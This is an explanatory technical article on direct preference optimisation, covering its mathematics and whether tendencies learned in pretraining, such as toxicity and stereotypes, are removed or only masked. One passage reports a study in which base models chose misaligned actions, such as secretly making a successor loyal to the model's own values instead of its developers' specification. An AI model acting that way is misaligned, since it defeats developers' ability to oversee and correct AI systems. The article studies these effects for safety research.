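# Direct preference optimisation and the tendencies a language model learns in pretraining

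## What does pretraining leave in a model, and what is preference training meant to change?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Researchers at Stanford University introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate reward model to score answers before it trains the language model. Developers still use DPO. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a DPO stage for a Japanese model family.

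DPO comes late in training, after the model has learned from trillions of words of text and picked up habits that its developers never chose and in some cases do not want. DPO may remove such a habit, make it rarer, or only suppress it on the kinds of prompt that the training covered. A habit that is only suppressed can come back when someone writes an unusual prompt or trains the model a little further.

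### Tendencies from pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text, gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and adjusts its parameters so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. The result, after a huge body of text, is the base model. The probability it gives to a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

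$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of T tokens, and π is the model. Pretraining does not distinguish text that a developer would endorse from text they would not. Learning insults and clichés helps the model predict the next token wherever the corpus contains them.

Toxic language is one tendency that models learn in pretraining. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), researchers sampled text from five language models with no prompt beyond the token that marks the start of a sentence, and used an automatic classifier to score each sample's toxicity from 0 to 1. On average, the most toxic of 100 samples scored above 0.5 for every model, and the most toxic of 1,000 scored above 0.9 for most models. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reports that GPT-2, given several tries at each prompt, produced at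 least one toxic continuation for 47% of non-toxic prompts. Further pretraining on non-toxic text cut that share to 22%, and on toxic text raised it to 77%, so the tendency depends on the training data.

Social stereotypes arise in the same way. If a corpus pairs nurses with "she" and engineers with "he", a model that predicts the corpus well will reproduce the pairing, even in sentences that don't indicate anyone's sex. Memorised text is the extreme case, because a passage that recurs often enough becomes predictable word for word. Repeated text is common on the web. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Index SLM Technical Report* that one drop-down menu of month names appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

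Pretraining text also contains a great deal about artificial intelligence, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. They used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 to generate 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, the model being tested is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. On the questions drawn from articles about AI safety, an ordinary base model of 6.9 billion parameters picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. A second model, pretrained on the same corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out, picked it 31% of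 the time. Random choice would give 50%, so the 45% means little alone, but the gap between the two models suggests that text about AI contributes to misaligned choices.

### Capability and propensity

A model's propensities (what it tends to produce) can differ from its capabilities (what it can produce). *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but does not do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, among them risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge, and found that they predicted differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities.

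A model's propensities change with the prompt. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) relies on this, since the tester uses system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to move a model up and down a scale for each trait. A measured propensity is therefore specific to both a model and a set of prompts. It is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour across those prompts.

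That share can be small without being zero. If a model gives a toxic answer 2% of the time, the chance that 100 independent answers include at least one toxic answer is 87%. Training that cuts the rate a hundredfold lowers that chance to 2%. Users would notice a great improvement, but the model would still give a toxic answer about once in 5,000 tries.

Preference training is mostly meant to change a model's propensities. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) class DPO in its usual form as reshaping, meaning that it moves probability among answers the model can already reach. They argue that supervised fine-tuning on example answers can also bring new behaviour within reach.

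### The stages of post-training in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, which makes it unusually easy to see where DPO fits in. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a late part of pretraining on a smaller, selected mix of text, added 100 billion, and a last step of 50 or 100 billion prepared the models for long documents. The midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base models have been trained on some text of the kind an assistant writes.

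Post-training covers everything after that. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without first writing out its reasoning, it has three stages.

| Stage | Data | Main purpose | Safety score after the stage (7B / 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2,152,112 prompts with example answers | Following instructions, holding a conversation, using tools | 89.5 / 92.1 |
| DPO | 259,922 preference pairs | Better and more concise answers than imitation alone gives | 89.9 / 88.9 |
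| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | Correct results in mathematics, code and precise instructions | 87.6 / 89.5 |

SFT trains the model to reproduce the example answers, which teaches it to respond like an assistant. It accounts for most of the post-training data but is still much smaller than pretraining. Tice and colleagues, who trained their own models on the same SFT mixture twice with some extra material, count about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3.

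DPO comes next, and Olmo 3 uses it largely to improve ability and style. Safety datasets supply about a tenth of the pairs. In an experiment on the reasoning version of the 7B model, Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the chosen answers alone, and the model's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with worse ones and used DPO, the score rose to 72.9. After DPO, the model also solved more competition problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each, which they take as a sign that DPO extended what the model could do. This conflicts slightly with the survey's description of DPO as reshaping, although the model may have solved a problem once in 300 attempts before DPO that it solves once in 32 afterwards.

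In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Programs score answers to prompts that involve mathematics, code or precise instructions, and a second language model grades open conversation. The prompts include no dedicated safety dataset. The developers also dropped the KL penalty, which would otherwise keep the model close to its starting point.

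The safety scores change little after SFT, and at 32 billion parameters DPO lowered the score by 3.2 points. Most of what makes Olmo 3 Instruct do well on these benchmarks was in place before DPO began. Other researchers can check such results, and some have rerun the training stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, repeated all three with the 7B model.

### What a preference pair contains

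*Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) gives a typical preference pair. A user looking for an expensive hotel on the east side of Cambridge asks whether the one on offer has free Wi-Fi. Both answers include a lookup of the hotel and confirm that it does. The rejected answer reads "Yes, Express by Holiday Inn Cambridge includes free Wi-Fi." The chosen answer adds the question "Would you like me to book a room for you?" Neither answer is wrong, so the pair records only that one is better than the other, and DPO trains the model on that comparison.

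Developers get their pairs in several ways. For much of the Olmo 3 data, a large model from another family (Qwen3 32B) wrote the chosen answer and a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected answer. Such data is off-policy, meaning the answers do not come from the model being trained. The LLM-jp-4 team instead sampled several answers from its own SFT model, had a judge model score them, and paired the best with the worst.

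The source of the answers can matter a good deal for safety. Li and colleagues, who built the Index models at the Chinese video company Bilibili, first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers to unsafe requests. Their SFT model gave these texts a low probability, and training it to prefer them made it refuse too much and lose other skills. They then used a system prompt to have the SFT model write its own refusals, and the side effects went away. The model could already refuse, so DPO only had to make refusal more likely on unsafe requests.

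A preference pair can also target a pretraining tendency directly. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) took harmless prompts known to draw toxic continuations and sampled 25 answers from a base model and 25 from a detoxified version of it. The preferred answer was the least toxic one from the detoxified model, and the rejected answer was one from the base model that scored at least 0.3 higher for toxicity. Developers also have to guard against the opposite fault, needless refusal. The preference data used to train reward models for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) includes harmless prompts for which the rejected answer is a refusal.

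### Four tests of removal

Suppose that such training works and toxic answers become rare. That result alone leaves open what happened to the tendency. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular facts, has faced the same problem for some years. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) already listed checks in other languages, with hostile prompts, through retraining and on the model's internal states. For a tendency, the checks come down to four:

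1. The behaviour is rare on ordinary prompts.
2. It stays rare on unusual prompts, such as paraphrases, other languages and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's training).
3. Under further training it returns no faster than it appears in a model that never had it.
4. No internal representation remains that can still produce it.

A tendency counts as removed when the model passes all four tests. If the model passes only the first, the tendency may just be masked, meaning that it is rare on ordinary prompts but still present and able to return. Every later result on DPO has to be judged against all four tests.

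Ordinary prompts are the weakest test of whether training has removed something from a model. In an experiment from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers trained the model Yi-6B to forget a set of facts, and its accuracy on them fell from 78.9% to zero. Jailbreaks recovered almost nothing, but training the model on the same facts again brought its accuracy back to 78.2%.

Testing a model only on ordinary prompts can miss knowledge it still has. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models that seemed to have forgotten certain facts because, on the phrasings used in training, they matched a model that had never learned them. On new paraphrases, they still predicted the facts better than the never-trained model, by an average of 2.82 nats (a unit of log-probability). Methods that add a term to the training loss suppressed only the phrasings in that loss, and 77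 to 87% of the models they produced failed this check. One of these methods, negative preference optimisation, is a close relative of DPO that uses only rejected answers.

The retraining test needs a comparison, because any model can learn a fact or a habit with enough training. A return to 78.2% is evidence against removal only if a model that never knew the facts would have taken longer to reach that score. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) made that comparison and found that many unlearned models regained the material faster. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on a corpus without text on dual-use biology. These models passed the test, resisting up to 10,000 steps of training on such text. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

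For the internal test, researchers examine the model's internal activity. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer reproduced a memorised secret. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, still detected the secret perfectly, and a single step of training on the secret brought it back. Fifty steps on related text that did not contain the secret did not, which suggests that restoring a masked item may take fairly specific training. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model can use it. Activation patching comes closer to showing use, because it copies internal activity from one run into another and checks whether the output changes to match. With this method, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) found knowledge that remained in the model even though its answers no longer revealed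 it.

These examples all concern knowledge, and tendencies are harder to test. A model that knows what an insult is can write one on request, so an unusual prompt is a fair test only if it does more than instruct the model to produce the behaviour. For the same reason, a representation of toxicity inside a model is weak evidence of a tendency unless it can still cause toxic answers when nobody has asked for them. The comparison model is also a problem, because pretraining it is very expensive and it may still have the tendency. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on filtered text still chose the misaligned action in almost a third of cases.

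## What does the mathematics of DPO say about the model it starts from?

DPO measures every change against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Its loss is derived from an objective whose known exact solution includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor. In theory, the derivation therefore shows whether a tendency can survive preference training, although real training only partly meets its assumptions.

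### The reward objective and its optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF already used. Let r(x, y) be a reward, a number that is higher for better answers y to a prompt x. For each prompt, the aim is to find the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

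The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from π. The second is the KL penalty, where π_ref is the reference model, β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is used because a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and because a model trained without the penalty might end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

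To find the best π, define a new distribution π* by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, a little algebra turns the whole objective into

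$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the only way to raise this quantity is to shrink the divergence between π and π*. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as an exponential tilt of the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. An answer with a very strong prior therefore takes strong evidence to overturn.

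### From the reward to the DPO loss

Computing π* directly is impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF approaches the optimum by reinforcement learning instead. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt and is the same for every answer to it. This matters because of how DPO connects rewards to people's choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model, the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

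$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring y₁, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the term with Z(x), leaving only probabilities that the two models can compute.

Now let π_θ be the model in training, with parameters θ. DPO puts π_θ in the place of π* and adjusts θ so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. Let Δ be the difference between an answer's log-probability under π_θ and its log-probability under the reference model:

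$$\Delta_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With y_w for the chosen answer, y_l for the rejected one and D for the set of preference pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from each model, and π_θ never has to generate an answer during training. At the start π_θ and π_ref are identical, so the expression inside σ is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The loss falls as π_θ raises the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's above its value under π_ref.

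Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, any reward function corresponds to some language model, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result.

The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about raters, and it can fail. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the model, each preference implies a reward difference of 1, so A's reward is 2 higher than C's and raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 73%, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though the raters' ordering is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences fit the model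 exactly when, for every three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A add up to zero. When they don't, even a bigger network can't fit the preferences exactly, and the reward that DPO learns is a compromise between them.

### What the optimum keeps from the reference model

The exponential in the formula for π* is positive for any finite reward, so every answer with a positive probability under the reference model keeps a positive probability at the optimum, however low its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a benefit, since it stops a model from collapsing onto a handful of answers. However, answers that a developer wants to remove also keep a positive probability. The formula also limits what DPO can add, because a good answer that is very improbable under the reference model needs a large reward to become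 common. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who class DPO as reshaping.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z(x) and gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose an SFT model refers to an unnamed nurse as "she" nine times as often as "he", and raters have no preference between otherwise identical answers. At the optimum, the ratio is still nine to one. A tendency that doesn't affect the preference labels therefore passes through DPO unchanged, unless it correlates with something raters reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes a related effect in reinforcement learning, where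 the optimal distribution tends to concentrate its probability when correct answers earn equal rewards and the KL penalty is weak.

These results apply to the reference model, which is usually not the base model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference wherever one exists. They had none for their dialogue experiment, so they made one by fine-tuning the base model Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers. SFT usually has no KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model, and it can make a tendency from pretraining more or less common before DPO begins. If SFT cuts toxic answers from 20% to 1%, for example, DPO starts from 1%.

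Some studies skip supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and apply DPO directly to pretrained models. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) did this with four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The pretrained model is then the reference model, so the experiment tests what DPO does to pretraining tendencies without SFT in between.

### A worked example

Suppose every answer to a prompt is either good or bad, and each good answer has a reward 1 higher than each bad one. Raters then prefer the good answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, the optimum divides the starting model's odds of a bad answer by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4.

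Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer to an ordinary prompt 20% of the time. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and dividing them by 7.4 gives 0.034, or a probability of about 3.3%. Now suppose it gives a bad answer 99% of the time to an unusual prompt, such as the opening of a hostile rant for the model to continue. The odds fall from 99 to 13.4, but the probability is still about 93%. A test on ordinary prompts would show a sixfold drop in bad answers, even though a user with the unusual prompt would hardly notice a change.

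Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the same result in terms of the raters. If a share α of them prefers the chosen answer, the optimum multiplies its odds against the rejected answer by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With α at 73% and β at 0.5, this is again e².

By the standard of the DPO loss, the model has learned the preference in both contexts, because the good answer has become more likely relative to the bad one. Wills and colleagues call the share of pairs for which this happens "contextual preference accuracy". A model can score perfectly on this measure and still produce the bad answer 93% of the time.

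The result depends heavily on β. With the same reward gap of 1, the optimum is:

| β | Odds of a bad answer divided by | Ordinary prompt (20% before) | Unusual prompt (99% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.4% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3.3% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.001% | 0.4% |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default. At 0.1, the optimal model almost never gives the bad answer in either context, so the formula alone does not imply that a tendency will survive on unusual prompts. A larger reward gap has the same effect as a smaller β. At β = 0.5, a gap of about 4 would lower the probability of the bad answer from 99% to 3.3%. A gap of that size means that raters prefer the good answer 98% of the time.

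The calculation assumes that the reward gap is the same in both contexts. Preference data often consists mostly of ordinary prompts, and the loss does not determine the gap on prompts unlike those. If DPO taught the model no distinction between the good and bad answers on the unusual prompt, the gap there would be zero and the bad answer would stay at 99%. Zhao and colleagues separate how often a model reaches a state (the prompt and the text written so far) from which token it picks in that state. An unusual prompt puts the model directly into a state that may have been rare in training.

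The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but training usually stops well short of it. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs in which the reference model had given the rejected answer the higher probability. They also examined Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model. After an adjustment for length, it gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 54% of pairs, compared with the 98% expected at the optimum for the median value of β they considered.

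Preference pairs are hardest to correct when the reference model makes the rejected answer much more probable than the chosen one. If the rejected answer is 99 times as probable, then at β = 0.5 the loss on that pair must fall from 0.693 to below 0.096 before the chosen answer becomes the more probable. The loss can therefore fall a great deal while the rejected answer remains more probable. For a tendency that the reference model shows strongly, the change in practice may be smaller than the table suggests.

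### When one answer always wins

The guarantee that no answer's probability reaches zero holds only when the reward is finite, and DPO's loss can call for an infinite one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a case where raters always prefer one of two answers. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference of 100% requires an infinite reward gap. Putting that gap into the formula for π* gives the losing answer zero probability for every β, so even a very strong KL penalty has no effect.

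Small samples often make a preference look unanimous. If 80% of raters would prefer an answer, there is a 51% chance that three raters will all choose it, and the data will then show a preference of 100%. As Chen and colleagues note, most preference datasets have a single rater or publish only the overall verdict. If each answer appears in only one pair, a rejected answer has never won, so the loss keeps falling as the model lowers that answer's probability, however small it already is.

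Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO values preferences. At its optimum, what counts is the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. A rise from 99% to 99.9% counts for slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability p itself, which cannot exceed 1. To write its loss, let h be the change in the log-odds between the two answers since the start of training:

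$$h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The IPO loss is a squared error with a fixed target of 1/(2β) for h. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, but the IPO loss rises when h moves away from the target in either direction. If two answers start at 50% each and one is always preferred, the DPO optimum gives the preferred answer 100% at any β. The IPO optimum gives it 73% when β is 0.5 and 62% when β is 1.

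Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference between DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three possible answers and one recorded comparison for each pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the answer that won both its comparisons, however strong the penalty was. IPO stayed close to the reference distribution when the penalty was strong. The experiment did not use a language model, and early stopping, which is standard practice, also limits how far DPO can move from the reference distribution.

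A penalty that stays effective also limits how far training can suppress an unwanted tendency. At β = 0.5, IPO's target is a change of 1 in the log-odds, which divides the odds of the rejected answer by 2.7. A bad answer that starts at 99% against a single alternative would end at 97%, even if every rater rejected it. DPO's weak regularisation is a fault when the labels are noisy, but it sets no such limit, so DPO would in theory push the bad answer's probability to zero.

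### Answers that appear in no pair

Even an infinite reward gap affects only the answers in the data, and preference data covers a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write. The 259,922 pairs in the DPO stage of Olmo 3 contain about 520,000 answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. The formula for π* assigns a probability to each of them, but the loss that DPO minimises is computed only from the answers in the data.

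Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers that are equally probable under the reference model and data that compares only two of them. The IPO and DPO losses depend only on the ratio of the two compared answers' probabilities. Suppose the loss is lowest when the first answer is twice as probable as the second. Probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0% then give the same loss as 2%, 1% and 97%, but a model with the second set would almost always give an answer that no rater has seen. A unique optimum requires data that covers every answer the reference model can give.

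*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises both methods for keeping the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to its reference value without keeping each answer's own probability close. Both answers in a pair can become less probable while their ratio improves, as Wills and colleagues also point out. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which could be better or worse.

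The effect on all these other answers depends on how the network generalises. Training against one insult changes parameters that the model also uses for other insults, so those may become rarer too. But insults in a different language or a different kind of conversation may be unaffected. The KL penalty in the original objective covered every answer the model might give, but DPO's loss applies it only through the recorded pairs. On other answers, the model stays close to its starting point largely because training runs are short and updates are small.

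### Why "never exactly zero" settles little

A language model computes its token probabilities with softmax, a function whose outputs are always greater than zero. Even a model that had never seen a particular insult in training would give it some tiny probability. A positive probability after DPO is therefore no evidence that a tendency has survived, and it cannot show whether DPO removed the tendency or only masked it.

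The size of the probability matters far more than whether it is above zero. A service that answers a million ordinary prompts a day would give users about 33,000 bad answers daily if DPO left them at 3.3%, as in the worked example with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 2, the optimum divides the odds of a bad answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A bad answer that started at 20% would then appear roughly once in five years, although its probability would still be above zero. Many services also discard the least probable tokens when they sample, and so might never produce it.

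A model can give a bad answer very rarely on average and still give it often on particular prompts. If one prompt in a million brings out the bad answer 93% of the time, such prompts add almost nothing to the daily count, but anyone who finds one can reuse it. The formula makes this possible because the reference probability remains a factor in every context. It does not establish that a given model has such prompts, and finding out requires a search with paraphrases, other languages and jailbreaks.

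The formula also covers only the probabilities of answers, while the tests of retraining and internal representation depend on the network that computes them. Two networks with different parameters could produce identical answer probabilities, yet a few steps of further training could restore the bad answer in only one of them.

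## What does DPO do to the probabilities of answers in practice?

DPO training usually stops well short of its theoretical optimum, and the resulting probabilities can be quite different from those at the optimum. In many runs, even the chosen answers become less likely.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

In the notation used above, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)]\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

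Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient. In the last bracket, one term raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and the other lowers that of the rejected answer. The factor σ(…) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the model moves towards the rejected answer, and falls towards 0 as it moves towards the chosen one. β scales the whole update and also appears inside the weight, so with a larger β the weight falls towards 0 after a smaller change in the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

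The weight DPO gives a pair of answers depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference model. Each pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, whether the reference model already ranks the answers correctly or makes the rejected answer 99 times as probable as the preferred one.

### A loss that depends only on a difference

Suppose both answers in a pair start with a log-probability of −20. After some training, the chosen answer is at −25 and the rejected one at −40. Their log-probabilities have changed by −5 and −20, a difference of 15. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, although the chosen answer is now about 148 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the rejected answer had stayed at −20 and the chosen one had risen to −5, which would make the chosen answer 3.3 million times more likely.

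D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that DPO can succeed in three ways: the probability of the chosen answer can rise while that of the rejected one falls, both can rise, or both can fall. A fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always bad, because the model may already write better answers. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, about 80% of the chosen answers come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so training that model to imitate them could make it worse.

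*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the chosen answer must become less likely. It rests on an identity for answers sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

Any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of answers sampled from the reference model. If the chosen answers are typical of the reference model, as they roughly are when SFT has already trained it on them, their average log-probability should fall too. But chosen answers that are better than the reference model's average can become more likely while its other answers become less likely, and this has happened in some experiments.

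### Likelihood displacement

When both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers gain the probability they lose. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability while the loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

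Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and single-token answers. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they report. They saw similar results when they skipped SFT and when they replaced DPO with IPO, the alternative loss with a fixed target.

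The geometry of the output layer explains how "Yes" can win. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state (the vector that the last layer produces) by a vector W for that token. Training on the pair moves the hidden state in the direction of W for "No" minus W for "Never". Any other token z then gains in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

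apart from a term that is equal for all tokens. The subtraction cancels much of what "No" and "Never" have in common, including their negative meaning. What remains can point towards "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

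A higher score should mean more displacement. Researchers tested this by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ordered from lowest to highest score, and every increase in score between groups came with more displacement. In the groups with low scores, the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits separating the two answers in a pair, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, did not predict displacement.

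Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two answers from each model to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark and marked refusals as preferred. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

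The models already refused most of the prompts, so for more than 70% of them both answers were refusals. DPO then pushed down one refusal in favour of the other, as with "No" and "Never", and probability moved to harmful answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually works well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is often benign.

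### The squeezing effect

Displacement can happen even when the two answers are dissimilar, because of how softmax responds when training lowers a token's probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Suppose a gradient step of size η lowers the log-probability of one rejected token by changing the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The rejected token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises by η times its own current probability, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase.

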